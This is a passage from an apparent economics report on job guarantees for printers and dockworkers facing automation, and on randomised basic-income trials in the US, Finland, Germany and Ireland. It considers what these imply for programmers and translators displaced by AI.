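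The composing rooms could empty faster once their workers reached retirement age. Most of the printers who walked out of the Times in 1962 were in their 40s. A printer who was 45 during the strike was 57 when the publishers gave the guarantee and 68 when the contract expired in 1985. A lifetime guarantee covers about a decade of wages for a 57-year-old, compared with about three and a half decades for a 30-year-old.

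Employers can also pay workers with job guarantees to leave early. At Detroit's newspapers, a contract that followed a long strike in the 1990s offered about 90 workers with lifetime guarantees $70,000 each to leave voluntarily, according to CWA, the communications workers' union. They could spread the payment over as long as ten years. Such a buyout suits workers who were about to retire anyway, and it costs the employer far less than years of salary.

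### The Pacific docks

Before containers, dockworkers moved most cargo piece by piece. They worked in gangs, stacking crates and sacks onto slings that a winch lifted into or out of the ship. On the Pacific coast, their contracts and customs capped the weight of a sling load, set the size of gangs and sometimes required workers to handle the same goods twice.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) ended most of these restrictions. The association represented the employers, and the dockworkers belonged to what is now the International Longshore and Warehouse Union. Employers could now change methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring people they didn't need. But they could not overload individual workers by speeding up the work, and they had to keep at least four workers in the hold when they brought machines into it.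 If the two sides disagreed on how many people a new method required, the employer's number applied until they settled the dispute.

The employers paid for this with a $29 million fund, made up of $1.5 million already set aside and $5 million a year for five and a half years. Part of it went to pensions and similar benefits, including money for early retirement. The rest backed a guaranteed number of paid hours per week, which the two sides later set at 35. The guarantee applied only if mechanisation, rather than a fall in trade, had reduced the work, and benefits would shrink in proportion if the fund ran short. This capped the employers' costs and left workers with the risk that machines would remove more work than expected. Strikes against the agreement cost the fund up to $13,650 a day.

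The workers did not need the wage guarantee during those years. Cargo volumes grew through the 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the registered dockworkers had enough work. Containers displaced much more labour later in the decade. Mechanisation was a central issue in a strike that closed the Pacific ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, and a new pay guarantee followed.

A version of the dockworkers' guarantee still exists. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) lists guaranteed pay for up to 40 hours a week and average earnings of $225,848 for fully registered dockworkers with at least 2,000 paid hours. The sheet comes from the employers, who have an interest in showing how well they pay. All the ports contribute to a shared fund according to the tonnage they handle, so busy ports support quiet ones. HeraldNet's *Portland dock work wanes but pay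 doesn't, thanks to union plan* reports that the average Portland dockworker drew only one day's pay from the fund in 2014. As work there dried up, payments reached $1.2 million in the first nine months of 2015, with busier ports such as Los Angeles bearing much of the cost.

The guarantee has made later automation easier to negotiate. In 2002 the union accepted scanners and computers that would eventually eliminate about 400 of 1,200 clerks' jobs. Bacon explains in *The Barbed Wire Straitjacket* that no clerk would be out of work, because the contract guaranteed every current member 40 hours a week for the rest of their career. Later contracts let employers automate whole terminals. Still, the number of dockworkers with any paid work in Los Angeles and Long Beach rose from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022, according to employers' figures in S&P Global. This is weak evidence that automation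 did no harm, because the count includes anyone paid for even one hour and the pandemic brought a surge of imports.

### The guaranteed annual income in New York

On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where dockworkers belong to the International Longshoremen's Association, the bargain took longer to reach. In 1958 New York members refused to handle containers that other workers had packed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972) records what followed. In 1960 arbitrators ordered employers to pay a royalty of 35 cents to $1 on each ton of containerised cargo. Employers also wanted to cut the standard gang from 20 workers to between 8 and 16, and strikes over this and other issues repeatedly closed the ports.

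The two sides settled in early 1965. Gangs would shrink to 18 workers in April 1966 and 17 in October 1967, and in return eligible dockworkers would get at least 1,600 hours of work or pay a year. In 1969 New York raised this to 2,080 hours, which is 40 hours a week for the whole year. Other ports said they couldn't afford as much. Baltimore and Philadelphia guaranteed 1,800 hours, and Hampton Roads in Virginia began with 1,600.

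The guarantee topped up whatever a dockworker had earned:

payment = 2,080 × hourly wage − (earnings + holiday and vacation pay + unemployment benefit)

At the 1976 wage of $8 an hour, the guaranteed income was $16,640. Someone with 1,200 hours of work and no other income to deduct would have earned $9,600 and received another $7,040. Each extra dollar of earnings reduced the payment by a dollar, so workers gained no money by working more until they passed 2,080 hours. A universal basic income avoids this problem because recipients keep the full payment whatever they earn.

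New York used strict attendance rules to make up for the missing incentive. The New York Court of Appeals described them in *55 N.Y.2d 11* (1982). Recipients had to register in person each day at a hiring centre, wait until employers had filled all the jobs, and take any job they were offered. They couldn't hold another daytime job, and they lost the guarantee for twelve months after three violations. These rules kept people who might have found other careers tied to the docks. Junior workers had to take the available jobs first, so the most senior could often go home on full pay. In *Working Class Community of Informal Resistance*, DiFazio (1981) studied senior Brooklyn dockworkers who rarely worked but still drew a full salary.

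In the year to September 1976, 5,098 people received payments totalling over $30 million, averaging about $5,900 each. Of these, 556 collected the full $16,640 without working. That would be more than $90,000 in today's money, over seven times the $12,000 a year in Andrew Yang's basic income proposal. The contract provided for these payments because the union had made employers pay to stop using these workers. Critics considered it an abuse to pay people so much to be idle.

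Employers at first financed the benefits with a charge on each hour of labour, which fell most heavily on ships that still used many dockworkers. During the 1970s they replaced nearly all of this with a charge on tonnage, so that container lines, which had saved the most labour, paid more. The new charge worked rather like an automation tax whose proceeds went only to displaced workers. The 1982 case arose when the Waterfront Commission, which regulated hiring in the port and charged employers a levy on their payrolls, wanted to count the guaranteed income as part of those payrolls. The employers objected that nobody had worked for the money. The judges sided with the commission, partly because the dockworkers had to turn up every morning and refuse other jobs to receive it.

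The fund was still paying benefits under the United States Maritime Alliance's *NYSA-ILA NY Agreement* (2004), nearly forty years after the first payments. Capital & Main reports that, over a somewhat longer period, the port's workforce fell from 35,000 dockworkers in the 1950s to 3,500, while handling much more cargo. The guarantee softened the decline for those who qualified but did not stop it.

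### The 2024 dock contract

East-coast dockworkers have since become less willing to accept automation in exchange for money. They went on strike for three days in October 2024, mainly over pay and automation. Krisher (2024) reported in *The longshoremen strike could cost the U.S. $7.5 billion a week* that the union might have the upper hand. In February 2025, nearly 99% of voting members approved a six-year contract, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). The contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports (FreightWaves, *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*).

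The United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract* (2024) raises the top basic wage in steps from $39 to $63 an hour by October 2029. Until it expires in September 2030, the contract also bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", and remote control of the large cranes that load and unload ships.

Employers may use other new technology only after agreeing with the union on staffing or completing a set procedure. Local negotiators have 120 days to reach a deal. If they fail, a joint committee gets 30 days, and any remaining disagreement must go to arbitration within another 30. Because an arbitrator can approve a machine that the union opposes, the union can delay automation that isn't banned outright but cannot veto it. Employers have to wait until the dispute is resolved, whereas the Pacific agreement of 1960 let them use a new method while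 the dispute continued.

The rules for yard cranes, which stack containers on land, are a compromise. Employers may install new remotely operated ones, but must provide at least one operator per crane whenever trucks and ships are being served at the same time. At some automated terminals abroad, one person supervises several cranes, which accounts for much of the labour saving. Terminals that break the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day into the local fund that distributes container royalties to dockworkers. If a terminal operator won't acknowledge a violation, the union may withhold labour.

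Shipping lines also still pay $1 a ton under the 1960 scheme, plus two later royalties of the same size, on containerised cargo that the union's members did not pack or unpack. The money supplements dockworkers' wages and pays for their health care, so they still share in the gains from containers. The new contract restricts further automation while it is in force.

### Why employers agreed to pay

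Both groups had power because they could stop work that their employers couldn't postpone. A newspaper that misses a day loses that day's sales and advertising for good, and a closed port holds up thousands of other businesses. This power lasts only while the machines can't run without the workers. New York's elevator operators paralysed the city with a strike at the end of the Second World War, but passengers then learned to press the buttons themselves. Between 1950 and 1970, the number of operators fell from over 24,000 to about 11,000, according to Freeman. Their union won some severance pay, pensions and retraining, but it couldn't stop the cuts.

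Printers and dockworkers also controlled who could do the work. Big Six ran a closed craft with long apprenticeships, and ports kept registers of dockworkers. These limits made strikebreakers harder to find and a guarantee affordable. The New York publishers knew their promise covered 1,785 people and that the number would fall every year. They could not have promised the same to anyone who might someday want to be a printer.

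Typesetters and dockworkers also benefited from work that was tied to a place. A shipping line that serves New York can't easily unload in Ohio, and publishers had to print a daily paper near its readers. New York's brewery workers had no such advantage. Freeman describes how a 1949 strike let large outside brewers expand in the city, and within two years three of Brooklyn's seven breweries had closed. Dock employers had a further reason to accept a costly deal because they bargained through associations that covered whole ports or coasts. Each employer paid into the same funds as its local rivals, so none could undercut the others by refusing.

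### The workers left out

The 1960 Pacific agreement applied to "present fully registered" dockworkers, "minus attrition". Partly registered workers and casuals did not qualify. In New York, a dockworker needed 700 hours in an earlier qualifying year to receive the guaranteed income, which excluded people who picked up occasional shifts. Boston excluded everyone the industry had hired after 1 October 1968. In 1978, the New York newspapers offered guarantees only to "regular" pressmen in exchange for the right to cut the workforce, according to The Harvard Crimson's *N.Y. Papers and Union Accept Basic Principles* (1978).

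People who might have entered these trades later had no part in the negotiations, and they lost the chance of a well-paid occupation that didn't require a degree. The current dock contract admits new workers, but they start at $30 an hour while colleagues earn $54, and they need four years of at least 800 hours each to reach the full rate.

Attrition is meant to shift the loss from current workers to new entrants. This may be defensible when entrants can easily find other work, as most would-be telephone operators did. It is harder to defend in software, where the payroll evidence suggests that entrants are already losing out. Many software companies already seem to be keeping their current developers and hiring few new ones, and promising lifetime jobs while ending hiring would formalize that practice.

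### Could programmers or translators get a similar deal?

Programmers can do damage by stopping work, since companies depend on software that only a few employees fully understand. But the damage is usually slower than when dockworkers stop, because a website normally keeps running for days or weeks without its developers, while cargo stays on the ship from the first hour.

The New York Times has already been through such a strike. Its Tech Guild walked out in the week of the November 2024 election, but the paper kept publishing. The NewsGuild of New York's *NY NewsGuild, NY Times Reach Tentative Deal on Historic First Tech Contract* describes the guild as the country's largest union of tech workers with bargaining rights. About a month after the walkout, the union won its first contract, with guaranteed annual raises and "just cause" protection, which generally means that the employer needs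 a good reason to discipline or fire someone. Just cause is an improvement on dismissal at will, but it doesn't normally prevent layoffs when the work disappears, so it falls well short of what the Times gave its typesetters in 1974.

Programmers also lack the other advantages. They need no licence or apprenticeship, employers can easily hire them abroad, and software companies don't bargain as a group. If 15% of developers leave a company each year, it can halve their number in less than five years by not replacing them, so it has little reason to pay for the right to cut jobs. The best prospects are probably in small groups that look after systems a company can't shut down, such as a bank's payment software. Even they would have to bargain before AI agents can maintain those systems unaided, because they would then lose their leverage. Big Six signed only two months after the Daily News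 had printed without its members.

Most translators are in a weaker position still. If a freelancer refuses an order, the work is delayed only until the agency finds another translator, anywhere in the world, or uses a machine. Union membership alone doesn't change this. The Newspaper Guild of New York has counted independent translators among its members, according to NYU Libraries, but freelancers still face the antitrust limits on joint bargaining. Interpreters employed by a court or hospital could bargain more effectively, because hearings and consultations can't wait for long.

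Sworn translators have the closest equivalent to the dockworkers' closed register. In many countries, courts and public offices accept certain documents only with the stamp of a state-authorised translator. This gives a limited group control over work that clients can't legally hand to a machine alone. But the rule covers only official documents, and it doesn't stop a sworn translator from using AI to do ten times as many, which would leave less work for the others.

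## Randomised trials of unconditional cash in the United States, Finland and Germany

Since 1968, researchers have tested paying people whether or not they work. New York's dockworkers, by contrast, received their guaranteed income only if they reported to a hiring centre each morning and took whatever work employers offered. Randomised trials are the best evidence on whether unconditional payments lead people to work less. A lottery decides who gets the money, so the recipients and the comparison group should be much alike at the start. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the money is the likely cause.

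| Trial | Recipients | Comparison group | Payment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle-Denver, from 1970 | Low-income families | Similar families without the payments (nearly 5,000 families in all) | A guaranteed minimum that shrank as earnings rose | Mostly 3 or 5 years |
| OpenResearch, 2020–23 | 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois | 2,000 similar adults on $50 a month | $1,000 a month | 3 years |
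| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | Other people on unemployment benefit | €560 a month | 2 years |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 people who lived alone at the start | 1,580 similar people without the payments | €1,200 a month | 3 years |

A payment can reduce work in two ways. People with more money can afford more free time, which economists call the income effect. If the payment shrinks as earnings rise, each hour of work also adds less to a household's income, which weakens the incentive to work. The American trials of the 1970s combined both effects. OpenResearch and the German organisers let recipients keep the whole payment whatever they earned, leaving only the income effect. Finland paid unemployed people about as much as they already received in benefits but let them keep it when they found a job, so its trial mainly tested a stronger financial incentive to work.

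### The negative income tax trials

The first American trials began near the end of the Johnson administration, and according to *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (2024) their main goal was to find out how far people would cut back on work if the state guaranteed them an income. They tested a negative income tax, a guaranteed minimum payment that shrinks as earnings rise. The guarantee level is the amount a family receives if it earns nothing. The withdrawal rate is the share of each dollar of earnings that the government subtracts from the payment:

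payment = guarantee − (withdrawal rate × earnings)

Suppose a family is guaranteed $4,000 a year, with a withdrawal rate of 50%. If it earns nothing, it receives the full $4,000. If it earns $3,000, the payment falls by $1,500 to $2,500, and the family's total income is $5,500. The payment reaches zero at earnings of $8,000. Below that point, each extra dollar of wages adds 50 cents to the family's income. At a withdrawal rate of 70%, it would add only 30 cents. The dockworkers' guarantee in effect had a withdrawal rate of 100%.

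The New Jersey trial, which also covered part of Pennsylvania, started with 1,216 two-parent families. It combined income guarantees of between 50% and 125% of the poverty line with withdrawal rates of 30%, 50% and 70% (*The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s*, 2024). Smaller trials followed in rural Iowa and North Carolina and in Gary, Indiana, and then a much larger one in Seattle and Denver.

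Recipients worked less. *The negative income tax* (1981), an article in the US labour department's monthly journal, called the evidence of shorter hours unequivocal, although the fall among husbands was as small as about 1% in one place. That year the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, put the reductions at about two hours a week for husbands (6%), 2.5 hours for wives (20%) and 2.8 hours for women who headed a family (15%). The percentage for wives is high partly because they averaged only 12.5 hours a week to begin with.

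*Effects of SIME/DIME on Changes in Employment Status* found that heads of families in Seattle and Denver who were on the negative income tax were more likely to leave a job than those in the comparison group, and that their spells without work were substantially longer. These spells included time when people had stopped looking for a job, so the measure is broader than unemployment.

These figures are less reliable than their long use in textbooks suggests. Families had a reason to understate their earnings, because reporting less brought a larger payment, and employers' records later suggested smaller reductions for several groups in Seattle and Denver. The lottery also seems to have gone wrong in places. In *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, Riddell and Riddell (2025) rechecked the data on two-parent families and found that in Seattle and Gary,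 the families with and without payments differed from the outset by more than a fair lottery should produce.

The Denver trial passed the check, and its results were close to those in the official report. Women's employment rate and hours both fell by 21 to 22%, and men's by roughly 6 to 10%. Riddell and Riddell also found comparable reductions in New Jersey and in a Canadian trial in Manitoba, where economists had long believed that the effect was close to zero. Women's employment there fell by 17 to 26%. The older New Jersey estimates left out about half the households, and the Manitoba estimates used incomplete and faulty data.

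The most politically damaging finding came from interim results in Seattle and Denver, which suggested that a guaranteed income raised the rate of family breakup by about 44%. In the same study, Riddell and Riddell show that this result came entirely from Seattle, where random assignment appears to have failed. They find no effect on divorce in Denver or Manitoba, and recipients in Manitoba reported being happier in their marriages.

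### OpenResearch's $1,000 a month

Most modern American trials pay a flat amount with no withdrawal rate. The most thorough was run by the non-profit OpenResearch in and around Dallas and Chicago from November 2020 to October 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, funded it, according to the Goethe-Institut's *Universal basic income*. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) describes how the trial affected people's work.

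Participants were 21 to 40 years old, with household incomes in 2019 of at most three times the poverty line. Average household income was about $29,900, so $1,000 a month raised it by about 40%. At the start, 58% of participants had a job and about a fifth had a bachelor's degree.

Most participants joined after a letter offered them "$50 or more" a month. All 3,000 began on $50, and a lottery then raised the payment to $1,000 for a third of them. The others kept their $50, which gave them a reason to stay in touch, and 96% of all participants answered the last main survey, two and a half years after the larger payments began. The researchers also had the wage reports that employers file with state unemployment insurance agencies, and daily diaries that participants kept on a phone app.

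Recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than people on $50 a month, though the confidence interval runs from under one point to about seven. A newer abstract by Vivalt and colleagues gives 4.1 points. The estimate combines employers' reports, which alone show a fall of 6.6 points, with surveys, which alone show a fall of 2.2. Employers' reports leave out freelance and gig work, so recipients who switched to it would be wrongly counted as jobless, but the surveys show no sign of such a switch.

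Recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Few recipients shortened their working day. Most of those who cut back had left their main job or not taken a new one, while the great majority of recipients carried on as before. An interviewee on the Goethe-Institut's site is therefore misleading in comparing the reduction to one long coffee break a day. If four people in every hundred give up a 40-hour job, the group's average falls by 1.6 hours, which is enough to account for the entire effect.

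Not counting the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year (roughly 5%) lower than the comparison group's. Their households' income was about $3,300 lower by the researchers' preferred estimate, or 29 cents for each extra dollar of payment, so each extra dollar left a household about 71 cents better off. The estimate for individuals is much less certain than the survey estimate for whole households. Its main component is a $1,600 fall in wages with a standard error of $900, so the data are compatible with anything from no loss of wages to a loss of more than $3,000.

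### What recipients did with the money and time

Supporters of basic income often argue that it lets people hold out for a better job, retrain or start a business, any of which displaced programmers and translators might need to do. The OpenResearch results are discouraging on nearly all of these points.

Recipients were more likely to have looked for a job and applied for one, but they appear to have sent fewer applications, about 4.7 over three months compared with 5.5 in the comparison group. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the usual 7.8, a small increase compared with what studies of longer unemployment benefits find. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of the jobs recipients took, on measures ranging from training and promotion to cancelled shifts, and can rule out a rise in hourly pay of more than 60 cents.

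Recipients as a whole did not study more either. People in their twenties seem to have got somewhat more education, but the difference could be chance, and older recipients if anything got less. Recipients were more likely to have an idea for a business and to be willing to take financial risks, but not measurably more likely to start one, although an increase of up to 2.6 percentage points remains possible. The new businesses were small. One recipient bought a vending machine for an apartment block, and others printed T-shirts.

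Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Parents spent no more time on childcare. Recipients reported greater wellbeing in the first year, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the second. They spent most of the money as it came in, and Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that they paid off almost no debt overall. A 2025 companion study found few effects on recipients' children, although parents spent more money on their children.

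The OpenResearch team asked specialist economists to forecast the trial's results. Their average forecast of the fall in work was fairly close, but they also expected higher hourly wages and more enrolment in education, and neither appeared.

The effects differed between groups in ways that bear on programmers and translators, though the researchers treat these differences as exploratory because small subgroups easily produce chance results. People without a bachelor's degree cut their work more than graduates, whose wages showed no fall. That would suggest a small effect on most programmers. But people from better-off households also cut back more than the poorest, which would suggest a larger one. Income from self-employment barely changed, which is mildly reassuring for freelancers, although the estimate is imprecise.

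The trial's chief weakness is that everyone knew when the payments would end. People who expect an income for life might behave differently. The gap in work between the two groups grew during the trial but seemed to narrow towards the end, when recipients took more steps to find a job. After the payments stopped, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

### Finland: a better reward for taking a job

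Unemployed people often gain little by taking a job, because they lose their benefits and pay tax on their wages. Finland tried to remove part of this obstacle. Its social insurance agency randomly selected 2,000 people from those receiving unemployment benefit in November 2016, according to *Results from the Finnish basic income experiment* by VATT, the Finnish government's institute for economic research. During 2017 and 2018, the people selected received €560 a month (*Universal Basic Income*, 2019) whether or not they found work, and they no longer had to look for it.

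The payment replaced a minimum benefit of the same size, so recipients gained mainly when they took a job. In *Removing Welfare Traps*, Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen (2021) calculate that the scheme cut the participation tax rate for full-time work, which is the share of a new wage lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits, by 23 percentage points. On a job paying €2,000 a month, this leaves the worker about €460 a month better off.

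Even so, recipients worked only 0.39 days more than the comparison group in the first year, according to BIEN, an international network that studies and promotes basic income. Many recipients kept using the employment services when they no longer had to, so dropping the duty to look for work didn't make them give up.

The second-year results look slightly better but are harder to interpret. The Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health reports that recipients worked 78 days on average between November 2017 and October 2018, six more than the comparison group. But in January 2018 the government introduced the "activation model", which cut unemployment benefits by about 5% for people who did too little work or training in a quarter. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a long-standing advocate of basic income, points out in Social Europe's *Basic income* that this rule applied to about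 two-thirds of the comparison group but slightly less than half of the recipients.

The basic income's true effect was larger than six days if the threat of a cut pushed people into work, because the threat affected more of the comparison group, and smaller if the threat mostly discouraged people. No one can separate the effect of the new rule from that of the basic income, because the government didn't introduce the rule by lottery. VATT's *Activation model made evaluating the basic income experiment more complicated* argues that this hardly matters in practice, since an effect of two days would lead to much the same conclusion as one of six. That seems right for employment policy, because few governments would adopt a basic income to gain a week of work per person per year.

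The choice of participants limited the trial's value more than the reform did. Many had been out of work for a long time, and health problems or outdated skills may have kept them from jobs more than money did. A translator between commissions who could take two days of work next week, but would lose benefits by doing so, might respond more strongly to a payment that doesn't shrink as they earn. The Finnish trial can't confirm this, but its design suits irregular freelance work better than ordinary unemployment benefit does.

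### Germany: too few people to rule out a fall in hours

The German trial is best known for showing that people on a basic income work as much as before. The Berlin charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") organised it with DIW Berlin, an economic research institute. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* says that around 140,000 private donors paid for it and that 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years. The randomised comparison covers 107 of them.

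More than two million people applied. To qualify, applicants had to be 21 to 40 years old, live alone, take home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month and not be long-term unemployed. The researchers sorted suitable applicants into groups of 32 with similar incomes, education, health and attitudes, and randomly chose two from nearly every group to receive the money. This gave each recipient close counterparts in the comparison group, which makes a small sample more informative.

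Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found almost no difference in employment between recipients and the comparison group. In social security records, the change in the share of people with a job was 0.3 percentage points lower among recipients. Bernhard and colleagues report the same result in a 2026 version.

The effect on hours is less clear. Recipients' average working week grew by 1.4 hours from its level before the trial, while the comparison group's grew by 2.8. Recipients therefore worked about 1.3 hours a week less than they probably would have without the money. Because the trial included so few people, the plausible range runs from 3.3 hours less to 0.6 hours more, so the difference isn't statistically significant. The records also show a shift of a few percentage points from full-time to part-time jobs, which is similarly uncertain.

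Public accounts of the trial tend to omit this detail. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) correctly wrote in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* that recipients did not significantly reduce their hours, but FRIBIS, a basic income research institute at the University of Freiburg, summarised the study as finding "no decrease" in their willingness to work. A trial with 107 recipients can easily miss a modest effect. The German estimated reduction of 1.3 hours is almost the same as OpenResearch's 1.4, which was significant because that trial had nearly ten times as many recipients. The German employment result also can't rule out a fall of 3.9 percentage points, since its margin of error is about five points each way.

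The American and German recipients may still have cut back on work in different ways. The Americans who worked less mostly had no job at all, whereas the Germans seem to have moved to part-time work. German workers generally have more scope to ask for shorter hours. Everyone in the German trial also lived alone at the start, so nobody then had a partner's wage at home to fall back on, though about a third lived with someone by the end of the payments. The German recipients sent fewer job applications (about one in six months, compared with 1.5 in the comparison group) and changed employer no more often. The researchers had expected the money to help people move to jobs they liked better.

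The German and American results conflict on wellbeing. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found that life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations and mental health by 0.31 in the German trial, which are large effects for any policy. Most of the gain remained 18 months after the last payment. They suggest that the American payments had less effect because recipients shared them with households of three people on average, while the Germans, most of whom lived alone throughout, could decide for themselves how to spend theirs. Germany's health insurance and stronger welfare state may also have helped.

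Another possible reason is that losing the German lottery may have made people unhappy, so the winners looked happier by comparison. German applicants knew that they were competing for €1,200 a month, whereas the American letters mentioned only "$50 or more". Bohmann and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely. The gap persisted for four and a half years, which supports their view, as few people stay upset about a lottery for that long.

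### Is working less a cost or a benefit?

Campaigners on both sides read these trials as proof of their case. The Foundation for Government Accountability's *Guaranteed Failure* treats the fall in work as a failure and calls on American states to ban guaranteed income programmes. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 American cash pilots and concludes that money strengthens employment rather than reducing it, partly because full-time work rose among participants in nearly 60% of programmes. That rise is weak evidence by itself, because people often join a pilot when they are doing unusually badly, and many would have found work anyway. The review also mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts.

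*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), by Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. Thirty were randomised trials with published employment results. In these trials, the payments raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but only four of the thirty had at least 500 recipients.

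Many pilots also paid too little, for too short a time, to show much about the effects of a basic income. Chelsea, Massachusetts, gave about 1,000 people $400 a month for nine months, with no significant effect on work. Compton, California, paid an average of $450 a month for two years, and recipients' other income fell moderately. OpenResearch paid more than twice as much for longer and found a clear fall in other income. Larger payments over longer periods probably reduce work more, but these places differ too much for a firm conclusion.

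Whether the reduction in work is bad depends on who bears the loss. Vivalt and colleagues argue that recipients' choices show how highly they value time away from work. A person who gives up a day's pay for a free day presumably prefers the day, so losing the wage does not leave them worse off. The rest of society loses the taxes on that wage and may have to pay more in benefits. Bernhard and colleagues estimate this cost in Germany at about €94 a month per recipient, mostly in lost income tax and social insurance contributions. That adds roughly 7.5% to the cost of the payments, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

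On this view, the fall in work is a modest drawback of the policy but not reason enough to reject it. Critics have a better argument about the long run. Someone who spends two years out of work may lose skills and contacts and earn less afterwards, and may underestimate that risk. The OpenResearch gap shrank after the payments ended, which is encouraging, but a few months of data are not enough to settle the question. The risk is probably greater for programmers than for most people, because their tools change so quickly.

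AI could also change how a basic income affects total employment. When employers have plenty of vacancies, each person who stops working leaves some work undone. But if AI leaves more programmers than jobs, an older developer who uses a basic income to retire early might free a job for a graduate, and total employment might hardly change. The trials can't test this, because they paid too few people to affect anyone else's chances of a job.

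### What the trials leave out

OpenResearch's recipients got $36,000 over three years, whereas the same $1,000 a month for 40 years comes to $480,000. Economic theory suggests that people should save most of a temporary payment and change their lives very little, so the trials might seriously understate how much a lifelong income would reduce work. But OpenResearch's recipients used nearly all of the money during the three years, while the standard calculation predicts that a typical 30-year-old would use only about 10%. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that they treated it as spending money for the month. If so, the trial may be a better guide to a permanent income than the theory implies, at least for day-to-day choices. Decisions such as whether to train for a career at all could still differ. Alaska pays its residents a permanent dividend, but it is much smaller.

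The trials also gave people money without taxing anyone to pay for it. Charities, donors and existing public budgets covered the cost, so recipients saw only the benefit. A national basic income would need large new taxes, and if these fell on earnings, they would reduce the reward for working. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a flat tax on all earnings paid for it:

net gain = basic income − (tax rate × earnings)

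This is the formula for a negative income tax, with the tax rate in place of the withdrawal rate. With a basic income of $12,000 and a 30% tax, someone earning $20,000 would gain $6,000, someone earning $40,000 would break even, and a developer on the median salary of $133,080 would pay about $27,900 more in tax than they received. The old trials are therefore closer to a fully funded basic income than OpenResearch's is, and they found larger reductions in work, especially among wives. But they enrolled only poorer families, so they can't show how well-paid developers would react to the tax.

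A trial also can't show how a universal basic income would affect wages and prices. Bernhard and colleagues point out that theory doesn't settle whether employers would pay more or less if everyone had a basic income. They might have to pay more because workers could afford to refuse bad jobs, or they might be able to pay less because workers would need the wage less. The trial's 107 recipients are too few to change wages in a country of more than 80 million people.

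None of the trials took place in a labour market where machines were steadily reducing demand for the recipients' skills. The fall in work among OpenResearch's recipients was mainly in Texas, where employment was growing faster than in Illinois. People may be readier to leave a job when they expect to find another easily, but this explanation is only a guess, because Texas also had lower living costs and less generous benefits. If it is right, experienced translators and programmers who fear that their occupation is shrinking would try to keep their jobs. Those already out of work might search for much longer than the trials suggest, because there would be fewer jobs to find.

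The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who have lost well-paid careers. The trials gave extra money to people whose other income was low but had not necessarily fallen, which let some of them take more free time. A developer who loses a salary of $133,080 and receives $12,000 is far poorer, and that drop in income would push the developer to look for work. Critics therefore can't use the OpenResearch results to predict that displaced programmers would stop trying. Nor do the results support the case that such a payment would be enough, since it would replace only 9% of the developer's pay. Ireland's payments to artists and the American AI Dividend for displaced workers go to people whose situation is closer to the developer's.

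## Basic income for Irish artists and for American workers displaced by AI

In 2022 Ireland began paying 2,000 artists €325 a week to help the arts recover from the pandemic and to steady artists' incomes, which vary from project to project. In March 2026 two American non-profits began paying $1,000 a month to a few dozen people who had lost work to AI. Both schemes are limited to a particular group, so someone has to decide who counts as an artist or who lost work to AI.

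### Who counted as an artist

The Irish scheme, Basic Income for the Arts, came from a government taskforce that made a three-year trial its first recommendation, according to BIEN's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025). More than 8,200 eligible people applied. A lottery gave 2,000 of them the payment, worth €16,900 a year before tax, and put another 1,000 in a comparison group, whose members got €650 a year for answering surveys. Recipients had to answer the same surveys, but they could spend the money as they liked and didn't have to produce any art in return. The payment counted as self-employed income for tax and means-tested benefits.

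The Government of Ireland's official guidelines, *Basic Income for the Arts Pilot Scheme* (2022), required applicants to provide two proofs of a creative practice. Accepted proofs included a contract, a published book, membership of a professional body, or a record of at least two failed grant applications. Up to 200 places went to people who had recently finished their training and had not yet established a career.

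Novelists, poets, playwrights and screenwriters qualified for the Irish artists' basic income. Non-fiction writers did too, unless they wrote journalism, textbooks, technical manuals or advertising. The guidelines list translators as ineligible under literature, along with copy-editors and proofreaders, so literary translators were excluded as well as commercial ones. A translator who also published poems could apply, but only as a poet. Website designers are also listed as ineligible, while programmers are on neither the eligible nor the ineligible list.

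Some of the Irish scheme's eligibility distinctions are hard to defend. It was open to architects but not potters, "art writers" but not literary critics, and non-fiction writers other than biographers. Officials published the list of eligible occupations seven months before ChatGPT's release, so they can't have had it in mind, but they left out several of the occupations that language models have since affected most.

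### Working time, income and wellbeing

Feldkircher and O Donnell's *Basic Income for the Arts* (2025) assessed the first two years for the government. Recipients spent 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the comparison group, including 5.3 more hours making work and 2.9 more on research and experiment, according to a summary in Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025). They also worked fewer hours outside the arts. Part of the difference arose because some of the comparison group stopped doing arts work. The share of that group who had done none in the previous six months rose from 6% to 13.5% in two years, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%.

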